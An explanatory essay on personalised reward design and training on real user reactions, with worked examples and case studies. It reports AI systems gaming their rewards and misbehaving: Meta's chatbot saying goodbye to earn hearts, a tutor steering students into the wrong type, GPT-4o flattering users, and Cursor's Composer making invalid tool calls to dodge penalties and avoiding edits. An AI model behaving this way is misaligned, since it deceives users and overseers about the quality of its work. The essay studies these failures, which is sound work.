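Nash learning uses no reward and instead looks for a policy whose answers no other policy would beat more than half the time. If each person provides only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about k/2. In the difficult cases, a few people value one answer highly while many others slightly prefer its rivals, and every comparison splits 50/50.

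At k = 5, a person chooses an ideal answer over a useless one 99.3% of the time. Without a KL limit, the exact bounds then guarantee at least 39% of the best average worth for Nash learning and 16% for a pooled reward. These are worst-case guarantees, so Nash learning does not always give a better answer than a pooled reward. If members always choose the answer worth more to them, Nash learning also picks A, because A beats both rivals.

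The exponential loss occurs when most comparisons involve an answer that the starting policy almost never gives. The pooled reward then fits those comparisons well but may misrank the answers the policy has to choose between. An obvious precaution would be to draw the compared answers from the starting policy itself, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be in that case.

A reward model with too few features can rank one answer above another that everyone in the group prefers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 proof of this for Bradley-Terry rewards built as a weighted sum of features. The proof uses two answers with almost identical features, so getting their order wrong adds very little to the training loss. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) adds a correction to each answer's score and looks for the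 smallest corrections that restore agreement with unanimous or majority choices.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead aims for a policy that reflects each group's share of the population. Proportional answers are fair in one sense, but they can miss a compromise that everyone would prefer. A policy that gave each group's favourite answer in proportion to the group's size would give A 60% of the time and C 40%, for an average worth of 0.8 to the majority and 0.2 to the minority. Always giving B would be better for both, at 0.9 and 0.4.

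### Who decides what counts as a group

The choice of groups can determine the winner. Suppose that 5% of all members, all from the 60% majority in the example, rate C at only 0.1. If the developer counts them as part of the majority, the majority's average for C falls to 0.47, and the rule that protects the worst-off group still picks C. If the developer treats them as a separate group, C's lowest group average falls to 0.1, and B wins with 0.4. In MaxMin-RLHF, the developer sets the number of groups before training, and that number can determine whether the rule protects these members.

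Once a developer has chosen the groups, each may still provide too little data. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) address this with a method, GPO, that predicts what one group prefers from a few examples. Despite its name, GPO does not reconcile groups with each other. A small model, separate from the language model, reads numerical representations of survey questions and possible answers, along with the share of the group that chose each answer, and predicts the shares for new questions. Zhao and colleagues train it on many groups, hiding some of each group's answers, so that it can adapt to an unfamiliar group without further training.

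GPO was tested on surveys covering 22 US demographic groups and 14 countries. When it was given 15 or 20 examples from a group it had not seen, its predictions matched the group's opinions 7.1% better than the next-best method for the US groups and 8.4% better for the countries. The questions were all in English and multiple-choice, so the results may not apply to longer answers. GPO could supply estimates for each row of the A/B/C table, but the developer would still need a rule for choosing between the answers.

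Zhao and colleagues allow any collection of people to count as a group. Demographic categories are easy to name and check, but they can hide disagreement. In the survey that accompanied Community Alignment, for example, people within a country often differed more than countries differed from each other. Categories also leave people out. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) reports results for 13 groups, but its researchers had to drop or merge others to get a stable most common answer for each. With the same amount of data and training, some groups gained more than others. The researchers caution that these differences aren't necessarily unfair, since groups may differ in how consistent their answers are or how far those answers are from the original model's.

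Groups based on people's choices may reflect their tastes more closely than demographic categories do. But these groups have no names, and someone the policy serves badly may have no way to find out which group they are in or ask to switch.

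## Combining the reward with other goals and training on it

A personal reward measures only how well an answer suits a user. A policy trained only on this reward could learn to give false or dangerous answers that the user likes. Developers therefore combine the personal reward with scores for other goals, then use the combined score to train the policy or to choose between finished answers.

### Four answers and two users

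Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol they can take for a headache, and the policy writes four answers, from a single sentence (A) to a full page (D). One reward model scores their general quality. Another scores how well they suit this user, who likes short answers. The developer adds the two scores with weights of 0.6 and 0.4:

total = 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × personal score

The training signal for each answer is its advantage, which is its total minus the prompt's average total of 0.59. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

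| Answer | Quality | Personal score | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 | +0.07 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.72 | +0.13 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.54 | −0.05 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.44 | −0.15 |

This is the core of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm. GRPO normally also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the totals, which leaves their signs unchanged.

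A second user likes long answers, so the personal scores are reversed. D has a total of 0.72 and an advantage of +0.13, while A's advantage drops to −0.21. If the policy cannot tell the two users apart, their signals largely cancel. The average advantage is +0.07 for B, −0.07 for A and almost zero for the other two, so the policy mostly learns to give B to everyone.

Now suppose answer A fails a safety check because it leaves out the maximum daily dose, and the developer sets its total to 0. For the first user, the average falls to 0.425 and the advantages become −0.425, +0.295, +0.115 and +0.015. Training now slightly reinforces D, which this user dislikes, even though D's score has not changed. A score of 0 discourages an answer whenever the others score higher, so the penalty doesn't need to be a negative number. If all four answers failed and scored 0, every advantage would be 0 and the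 policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

The small boost to D does little harm because B's advantage is still 0.28 higher than D's. If the starting policy gives the four answers equally often and β = 0.1, the safety check raises D's share at the optimum from 3.4% to 5.0% and B's from 56% to 82%. A's share falls from 31% to 0.06%.

### Weighted sums and hard constraints

In a weighted sum, a high score on one goal can make up for a low score on another. With weights of 0.6 on quality and 0.4 on personal fit, an extra 0.3 of personal fit makes up for a loss of 0.2 in quality. A false but pleasing answer that scores 0.2 on quality and 1.0 on personal fit totals 0.52, which beats the 0.50 of an accurate answer that scores 0.7 on quality and 0.2 on personal fit. Raising the weight on quality to 0.65 would reverse that result, but personal fit could still make up for a smaller error. Developers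 usually find workable weights by trial and error, sometimes in a deployed product.

Such trade-offs are reasonable for matters of style, since a user who wants short answers accepts some loss of detail. They make less sense for safety and accuracy. A hard constraint removes the trade-off by counting personal fit only after an answer has passed the checks:

total = 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × personal score if the answer passes, and 0 if it fails

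Gârbacea recommends this general approach, in which a system satisfies the user's preferences as far as fixed constraints allow. However, a pass/fail check gives no credit for an answer that almost passes, so a policy that rarely passes gets little guidance on how to improve. Also, if the check misses a certain kind of error, answers with that error can again earn reward for personal fit.

Even with a perfect check, the trained policy can still fail. In the example, it would give answer A about once in 1,600 requests. Scoring failures at −1 instead of 0 would widen the gap and reduce this to about once in 36 million, at least at the theoretical optimum. Running the check again on each finished answer before the user sees it is a more dependable precaution.

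The check should be separate from the personal reward model. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, started with a reward model that had already learned to judge safety and reasoning, and fine-tuned copies of it on individual users' choices. On two synthetic datasets, the copies predicted those choices better but did up to 20% worse on tests of safety and reasoning. In one of these datasets, the simulated users differed only in the expertise, detail and style they wanted, so the decline did not require anyone to prefer unsafe answers. Performance hardly changed on a third dataset, of Reddit summaries, where the annotators mostly agreed.

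### Scores on different scales

In the four-answer example, personal fit affects the combined reward more than quality does, even though quality has the larger weight (0.6 versus 0.4), because the personal scores range from 0.2 to 0.9 and the quality scores only from 0.5 to 0.8. If the developer first rescaled each set of scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then applied the same weights, A's advantage would change from +0.07 to −0.22, and training would discourage an answer that it previously reinforced.

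*GDPO* (2026) recommends normalising each reward separately because adding them first loses information. For example, if one of two answers to a prompt passes one check and the other passes none, their totals are 1 and 0. If one answer to another prompt passes two checks and the other passes none, their totals are 2 and 0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns both pairs into +1 and −1. Normalising each check separately and then adding gives +1 and −1 for the first prompt, but +2 and −2 for the second. A safety constraint should still apply to the total, because if it were added as another reward, a high personal score could outweigh a failed safety check.

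Differences between users cause a related problem, because comparing four answers with their average shows which is best but not whether any of them is good by this user's standards. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, sort users into clusters with similar preferences and compare each answer with the cluster's past rewards. If those rewards have averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the four totals for the first user give advantages of +1.6, +2.2, +0.4 and −0.6. Training then reinforces C because its total is above the cluster's average. However, a difficult prompt can make every answer look bad.

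The Apple researchers tested this method by training a model to predict which of four films a person would watch next. The model was correct 65.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained with ordinary GRPO. Using ten clusters also worked better than using one.

*From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines both ideas in PARPO, a method for AI agents. PARPO calculates one advantage for task quality and another for personal fit, then adds them with weights. The baseline for personal fit is normally the average for the current answers, but it cannot fall more than a set distance below the user's running average. So if all the answers suit the user unusually badly, they can all get negative personal advantages.

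On a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained this way got an overall score of 0.77 from an automated judge. Removing any one of the personal reward, the quality reward, or the user's running average lowered the score to 0.72. Removing the quality reward lowered the personalisation score from 4.23 out of 5 to 3.77, almost as much as removing the personal reward, which lowered it to 3.75. The two goals may support each other in this kind of task, because a plan that suits the user is of little use if the agent cannot carry it out.

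### The bounds of personalisation

Setting a constraint requires a list of things that no user's preferences can change. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) proposed dividing decisions about these limits into three tiers. The last column shows where each tier would fit in a reward.

| Tier | Who decides | Example | Place in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed restrictions | The model provider, following the law | No terrorist content or threats of violence | A check that applies to every user |
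| Optional restrictions and requirements | The model provider or the company that builds the application | Several viewpoints on whether to legalise cannabis | A further check, or a term with the same weight for everyone |
| Personal requirements | The user | A rude or sarcastic tone | The personal score |

A lower tier cannot override a higher one, so a user could ask for sarcasm but not for advice on making a bomb. Kirk and colleagues would allow models to express different political views to different people within the limits of liberal democratic values, which would rule out fascism. They acknowledge that drawing these lines involves contentious value judgements.

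Gârbacea bases the limits of personalisation on who bears the consequences. Style, tone, length and format mainly affect the user, so they are suitable for personalisation. Subjects that depend on people's values, and conversations with vulnerable users, require safeguards such as transparency and user control. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm to others should be the same for everyone. Under this rule, misinformation should never earn a reward, even if the user consistently prefers it.

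Tone and content are hard to separate in practice. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that personalised models generally gave more emotional validation. Whether they kept their independent judgement depended on their role, such as adviser or debating partner. A developer who rewards warmth may therefore need to correct the score for a bias towards agreement.

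A check on accuracy also misses answers that are true but one-sided. If a user always chooses answers that support their view on immigration, a policy could satisfy both the check and the user by giving only the facts that support that view. Kirk and colleagues give the example of requiring several viewpoints, which addresses this problem. Gârbacea proposes a similar constraint and adds that many users would prefer not to be in a filter bubble.

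Some critics think that bounded personalisation allows too much. One objection, which Gârbacea discusses, is that a detailed profile makes a model better at manipulating its user, even if its answers are limited. Gârbacea replies that a model trained on majority preferences also influences people, by imposing the same norms on everyone. That is a good reason to doubt that any design is neutral, but a system that has information about one person's weaknesses still poses a particular danger. Limits on what the system may learn and store would address that danger more directly than limits on what it may write.

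Another objection is that companies cannot be held to account if every user has a different model. Gârbacea answers that the core standards would stay the same for everyone. Dong and colleagues' results suggest that auditors should test whether those standards hold for many different users, since personalisation can unintentionally weaken a model's judgement of safety.

Others worry that providers would have too much power. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) supports universal ethical boundaries but warns that centralised goals risk imposing the values of a model's creators on all its users. This concern applies to the top two tiers of Kirk and colleagues' framework. Kirk and colleagues call the provider's influence over everyone else both an opportunity and a threat. Gârbacea suggests setting the limits through open deliberation and letting people contest them. The case for a universal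 limit is strongest where an answer is false or would harm someone else, and weaker where a company simply finds an opinion distasteful.

### Applying the combined score

A developer can use the combined score to change the policy or to select its output. The table compares five ways of doing so.

| Method | Main cost | Extra delay for each answer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy per user | Training and storage for every user | Little | Too little data, and safety problems that differ between copies |
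| One policy told who the user is | One large training run | Little | The policy ignores or misreads the description |
| P-RLHF | One training run and a small vector for each user | Little | New users get generic answers |
| Best-of-N | N answers for every request | Little if the answers run in parallel, but up to N times as long otherwise | No answer suits the user, or the reward model picks the wrong one |
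| Reward-guided decoding | Many scores for every token | Large | The reward model misjudges unfinished text |

A separate policy for each user allows the largest changes in behaviour. But a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a million copies would need 14 petabytes. Small adapters, such as the low-rank matrices described earlier, need far less storage, and Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of them from a single graphics processor. The developer still has to train an adapter for each user and test whether it weakens the model's safety.

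A single policy can instead take a description of the user, or a vector that represents them, as input. The Apple study and PARPO train such a policy on many users, using each user's own reward. A new user then needs only a description, and correcting that description can change the next answer. This works only if the policy has learned to use the description.

P-RLHF, the method of Li and colleagues that produced empty summaries for users who always preferred shorter text, learns the user vectors and the policy together. It places a few vectors for the user in front of the prompt, as if they were extra words. In one version, each user has a shared part and a personal part. In another, each user is a blend of 10 or 100 shared vectors. Training uses a personalised form of direct preference optimisation, with the loss:

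α × (DPO loss with the user's vector) + (1 − α) × (DPO loss with the shared vector)

Suppose β = 0.1 and, with the user's vector, the policy is ten times as likely as the starting policy to give the chosen answer and a tenth as likely to give the rejected one. The DPO loss is then −ln σ(0.1 × (ln 10 + ln 10)), or about 0.49. If the policy with the shared vector is unchanged from the starting policy, its loss is 0.69, and with α = 0.5 the combined loss is 0.59. The shared-vector term trains the policy to answer users without any information about them, so new users get roughly what ordinary DPO would give them.

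Personalised DPO has no explicit score that a developer could constrain, so the developer has to add other goals through the data, for example by leaving out pairs in which the user chose an unsafe answer.

Li and colleagues tested P-RLHF on six simulated users with different tastes. GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of ordinary DPO in 91% of comparisons on average. On PRISM, where both models were also given what participants had written about themselves, different versions of P-RLHF won 62% to 66% of comparisons. GPT-4o judged only 76 conversation turns from 20 people in this test. A tie counted as a win for both sides, so two equally good models would each score above 50%. A version that used only the learned vectors won 51% of comparisons for the same 20 people and 65% for a sample of 70, which suggests that the smaller test was too noisy to be precise.

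Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged. It draws N answers, discards any that fail the checks and shows the user the remaining answer with the highest total. With the four answers about paracetamol, the first user would get B and the second would get D. Because the constraint is strict, the system needs a fallback, such as a refusal, for when every answer fails. Kirk and colleagues noted in 2023 that several studies had found this kind of selection competitive with full RLHF training.

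But selection cannot produce an answer that the policy would not write. If only one answer in 100 suits a user, drawing 16 gives a 15% chance of finding one, and reaching a 50% chance takes 69. The reward model must also score that answer above the others. Cai and colleagues' personal reward model predicted about 65% of new users' choices on PRISM, so using it to choose between two similar drafts would give the user the better one only about two-thirds of the time. Drawing more answers also raises the chance of selecting one that the reward model scores too highly.

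Reward-guided decoding uses the reward model's scores to adjust token probabilities while the policy generates its answer. Suppose the policy would begin with "Briefly" 20% of the time and "There" 80% of the time, and the reward model scores the first opening 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, the adjustment raises the probability of "Briefly" to 65%. The system repeats this for every token. Scoring 20 possible tokens at each step of a 300-token answer takes 6,000 scores, compared with four for best-of-4.

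A reward model trained on complete answers may also give unreliable scores to fragments, and it may be impossible to check whether an answer is safe until it is finished. For example, giving a dose of paracetamol without a daily limit is dangerous if the answer ends there, but harmless if the next sentence gives the limit.

The best method depends mainly on how often someone uses the system and how quickly their preferences change. Best-of-N suits a new profile that may be wrong, because the developer can correct the profile without retraining the model. For millions of frequent users, a single policy that takes the user's identity as input avoids both keeping a separate model for each user and generating extra answers to each prompt.

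### Rewarding a model for learning about its user

All these methods need some information about the user, which a new user has not yet provided. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a policy to obtain it during the conversation. After each reply from the user, a separate model estimates the probability that the user belongs to each of several types. The policy then receives an additional reward:

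curiosity reward = probability of the true type after the reply − probability before it

Suppose a student learns best through stories, and the model initially gives this type of student a probability of 0.5. The policy asks how the student likes to learn, and the probability rises to 0.9. It stays at 0.9 after the next turn and then reaches 0.95. The curiosity rewards for the three turns are 0.40, 0 and 0.05, which total 0.45. Asking the same question again would add almost no reward.

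A simpler version gives the policy a reward at every turn equal to the current probability minus 0.5. For the same conversation, the rewards would be 0.40, 0.40 and 0.45, and each further turn would add another 0.45. In the experiments, policies trained on this version learned to make conversations longer, which lowered their quality.

Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that rewards based on differences do not change which policy is best, but can make that policy easier to learn. The theorem applies to conversations that continue indefinitely. In a conversation that ends, the differences add up to the total increase in probability, so the policy earns a bonus for having identified the user by the end. The researchers also gave the curiosity reward nine times the weight of the ordinary reward. The change in behaviour may therefore reflect a different goal as well as faster learning.

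In the main experiment, a language model taught school topics to a simulated student who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. The ordinary reward measured the general quality of the conversation and took no account of the student's preference. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared each policy with one trained on the ordinary reward alone:

| Additional reward | Wins on personalisation | Wins on conversation quality |
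|---|---|---|
| Increase in the probability of the true type | 75% | 40% |
| Increase in the logarithm of that probability | 74% | 58% |
| Current probability of the true type, at every turn | 63% | 41% |
| Certainty about the type, whether right or wrong | 48% | 65% |

Only the logarithmic version won more than half of the comparisons on both measures. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between students. With the reward in the first row, the policy won 94% of comparisons on personalisation for students who liked stories, but only 57% for those who liked hands-on activities. The ordinary policy already tended to suggest activities, so there was less room for improvement with the second group.

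Rewarding certainty led to what the researchers call "controlling behavior". In one conversation, the student said they loved stories, and the teacher replied that it preferred hands-on learning too. The student went along with this, which made it easier for the model to confidently assign them the wrong type. This policy almost always lost on personalisation for students who liked stories, but it won more comparisons on conversation quality than any other policy in the table. A developer who measured only quality would therefore have chosen it, even though it ignored what half of the students wanted.

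The researchers also created a task in which an adviser recommends exercise to simulated users. Each user has 20 attributes, such as age, personality and injuries, but only five affect the right recommendation. The researchers report an 88% success rate for a scripted agent that asked fixed questions. This shows that the task can be solved, but not that the curiosity reward teaches a policy to solve it.

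The method is harder to use with real people, because computing the reward during training requires knowing the user's true type. A developer could instead reward questions that improve predictions of the user's later choices, much as PLUS rewards useful summaries. The reward would also need to account for the burden of each question, since users may find questions tiresome or prefer not to reveal the answer.

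## Training on the reactions of real users

Several companies have trained models on how users, rather than paid annotators, react to answers, such as by tapping a heart, accepting a suggestion or continuing the conversation. The companies pooled reactions across users to build the rewards, so the results show what happens when a model is trained on reactions, but not how well it served individuals. A reward fitted to one user's reactions would probably have the same weaknesses and be based on far less data.

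### Meta's reward for heart reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to mark it with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used these hearts as a training signal. They wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to lasting satisfaction. To check the link, they compared new users' first-day reactions with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later. Users whose heart ratio was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already enjoy chatting with an AI may both give more hearts and return more often.

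Users give a heart to only about 0.1% of answers. Nearly all good answers lack one, so a missing heart is weak evidence that an answer was bad. Hearts cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often leave one as they say goodbye.

The reward model, P[Love], takes up to ten turns of conversation as input and estimates the probability that the latest answer will get a heart. Han and colleagues trained it on a million answers, chosen so that 10% had hearts. The loss is −ln P[Love] for an answer with a heart and −ln(1 − P[Love]) for one without. Users don't have to compare two answers to the same prompt. In a trial on a public dataset, splitting preference pairs into separately labeled answers lowered accuracy at picking the better answer by only 3%.

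P[Love] was good at predicting hearts. Given pairs of answers from later conversations, one with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with live changes in the rate of hearts. However, Meta had not trained any of those versions to maximise the score, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well the score would predict hearts for a version that was. P[Love] was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

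Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and the weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The researchers applied each score to its own set of prompts instead of adding the three together for each answer, so a charming but useless answer to a P[Love] prompt could still earn a high reward. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

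| Weight on P[Love] | Live change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

A 28% gain means hearts rose from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million answers. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 18.7%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one person may send many of them.

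Han and colleagues describe the helpfulness losses as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward score mean little by themselves. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 0.25-point gap means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the most heavily trained version's about 56% of the time. For the 0.07-point gap, the figure is 52%.

The rise in goodbyes is a clear case of reward hacking. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users gave hearts when a conversation was ending anyway. The trained model began to end conversations itself, and when one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on P[Love] also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

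But the goodbyes explain little of the gain. If messages with "bye" stayed twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by about 2%. Much of the other 26 points probably came from a more cheerful tone, which was the most visible change. The largest gains were in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. A filter that removed the word "bye" would therefore have fixed the obvious fault but left most of the gain, and hearts don't measure whether the new tone helped anyone.

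The researchers preferred the version with a weight of 0.1. They also suggested, but did not test, counting P[Love] only when an answer's helpfulness score is high, which would make helpfulness a constraint.

### Four biases in user signals

Meta also runs a service where people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of the service's model, eight of them deployed after the public launch in July 2024. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared how engaging the answers were. The team also trained models to predict five user signals: hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes.

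Nie and colleagues concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning. They gave four reasons, shown here with the behaviour each could encourage.

| Bias | What happens | What training could reinforce |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Users ignore a useful clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer | Long answers in place of questions |
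| Ending bias | Users give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and good wishes are common | Flattery and farewells |
| Uneven rates | The ratio of positive to negative labels differs between, say, romantic role-play and image requests | Signs of a popular type of conversation |
| Confounding context | The reward model relies on the user's mood in earlier messages | Little of value, because the latest answer hardly affects the score |

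Uneven thumbs-up rates across types of conversation make a reward model seem more accurate than it is. Suppose half of all answers are in role-play, where 2% get a thumbs-up, and half are in image requests, where 0.5% do. A model that scored answers by conversation type alone would still rank a liked answer above another answer 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Some of P[Love]'s 85% may have come from this shortcut. Comparing answers to the same prompt would be a fairer test. The shortcut could also affect a policy's behaviour if the policy could get more reward by turning an ordinary chat into a romantic one.

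Neither hearts nor continued conversation measures whether users have finished what they came to do, and the direction of the error depends on the signal. Hearts rewarded Meta AI for ending conversations, while a reward for continued conversation could encourage a model to prolong them.

Nie and colleagues used only two of the signals, thumbs-up and continued conversation, and only to help choose which sampled answers would become training examples. This limits the damage from a flawed score, because the score can only select from answers a model has already written.

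Correcting the reward model does not always correct the policy. In one experiment, researchers removed all emojis from answers before scoring them, so that emojis could not earn reward. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute the increase to the policy copying the style of earlier turns in the training conversations. They now clean the prompts as well and track features such as emojis and stock phrases throughout training.

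### A higher reward and lower engagement

The twelfth version, V12, fit its reward model too closely. Before each release, the team measured a win rate, how often the reward model scored the new version's answer higher than the old one's. A rate of 50% means no improvement, and successful versions usually had rates between 50% and 65%. V12's win rate was 70.7% on prompts from user traffic but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testing. In a week-long live test, engagement depth, the amount of activity among people who used the service, fell by 2.9%. Engagement breadth, the average share of periods in which people were active, rose by just 0.05%.

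Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy towards answers that the reward model could not judge reliably. They capped the win rate at 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and treated a large gap between the two sets of prompts as a warning. The next three versions kept to these limits, and engagement improved again. The cap is only a rule of thumb based on a few releases, and nobody tested those versions without it. Annotators supplied the main reward for V12, so its failure is better evidence about learned rewards in general than about user reactions. The team nevertheless cites that failure as one reason for keeping user signals out of reinforcement learning.

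Heavy emoji use was another possible warning sign, but it had already appeared in V11, one of the best releases, which raised engagement depth by 18.2%. Emoji use alone would not have distinguished V11 from the worst release.

Seven of the eight deployed versions increased engagement, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. But engagement, which was the target, is not the same as benefit to users. Both measures rise when someone neglects friends to talk to a character all evening, and they rise little when someone gets useful advice in two minutes and leaves content. The annotators' comparisons don't show whether users benefited either, because the annotators also judged which answer was more engaging.

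### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to reduce the harm and started withdrawing the update the next day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The company thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers and training can magnify that preference. OpenAI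 did not publish the weights or a test that removed one change at a time, so the ratings' contribution is likely but unproven.

Several changes can each pass on their own but fail when combined. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the gap by 0.08 towards flattery. With any one change, the frank answer still leads by 0.12, but with all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.04. If the starting policy gives both answers equally often and β = 0.1, the frank answer's share at the optimum falls from 88% with no changes to 77% with one and 40% with all three.

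OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the tests the company required before a launch measured it. The automated tests generally looked good, though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with other users'. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to their reactions than to the testers' concerns, and later said this was "the wrong call".

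The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. It relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, and the new reward also used thumbs ratings. If a model earns approval through flattery, the flattery will improve its results on such a test.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. But long-term satisfaction is hard to measure. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that a candidate for the April update won its A/B tests because users returned more often, although the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. If that account is right, return rates also favoured a sycophantic model, even though they reflect a longer period than a thumbs-up does. People may return because a chatbot helps them or because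 they have come to depend on it.

The new reward cannot explain all of the trouble either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, trace some of the first signs to March, before the update, when OpenAI's leaders were receiving puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT.

OpenAI deliberately reduced sycophancy in GPT-5, released later that year. VentureBeat reports that the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% to under 6%, and that many users found the changes jarring. A reward based on those users' immediate reactions might well have made the model more sycophantic again.

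Users can also approve of conversations that carry more serious risks. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, make value judgements for them or take over personal decisions. In one pattern, Claude wrote dozens of ready-to-send romantic messages, which users appeared to send with few changes. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

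This does not prove that users approved of the risky behaviour itself, because such conversations are more common on subjects like relationships, where people may give a thumbs-up more readily for other reasons. But some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and felt that the words were not their own. A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would have recorded only their first reaction.

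### Accepted and rejected code

Programmers using the code editor Cursor give a more regular signal than Meta AI users, who put a heart on one answer in a thousand. Cursor's Tab model suggests the next change to their code, and they accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and nearly every suggestion it shows provides feedback, because the programmer either accepts it or doesn't.

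In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how Cursor turns these decisions into a reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance has an expected reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model gets a higher reward by showing nothing. Rewards of 0.5 for acceptance and −0.5 for rejection would raise the threshold to 50%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, because it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to make more suggestions elsewhere in the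 code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions per request as before. The benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality, since a programmer may accept a suggestion and then find a bug in it.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, updates the model, checks it for regressions and releases it, as often as every five hours. Because the cycle is short, the training data come from a model almost identical to the one being updated. Fresh data also helped Meta's character team, who found that training on prompts from the latest version's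 conversations gave 10.6% more engagement depth than training on older prompts.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether an edit stays is a more demanding measure than whether the user pressed Tab, because the user has had time to find problems.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a command in the wrong format. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could not count against it. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write.

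Tab's simplified reward shows why this happens. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an attempt has an expected reward of −0.05, so any action that earns 0 is better. This is sensible for Tab, because a user who sees no suggestion keeps typing, but a user who has asked Composer to fix a bug still has the bug if Composer avoids the task. Cursor began counting broken calls as failures. It noticed the excess of questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward to stop the decline in edits.

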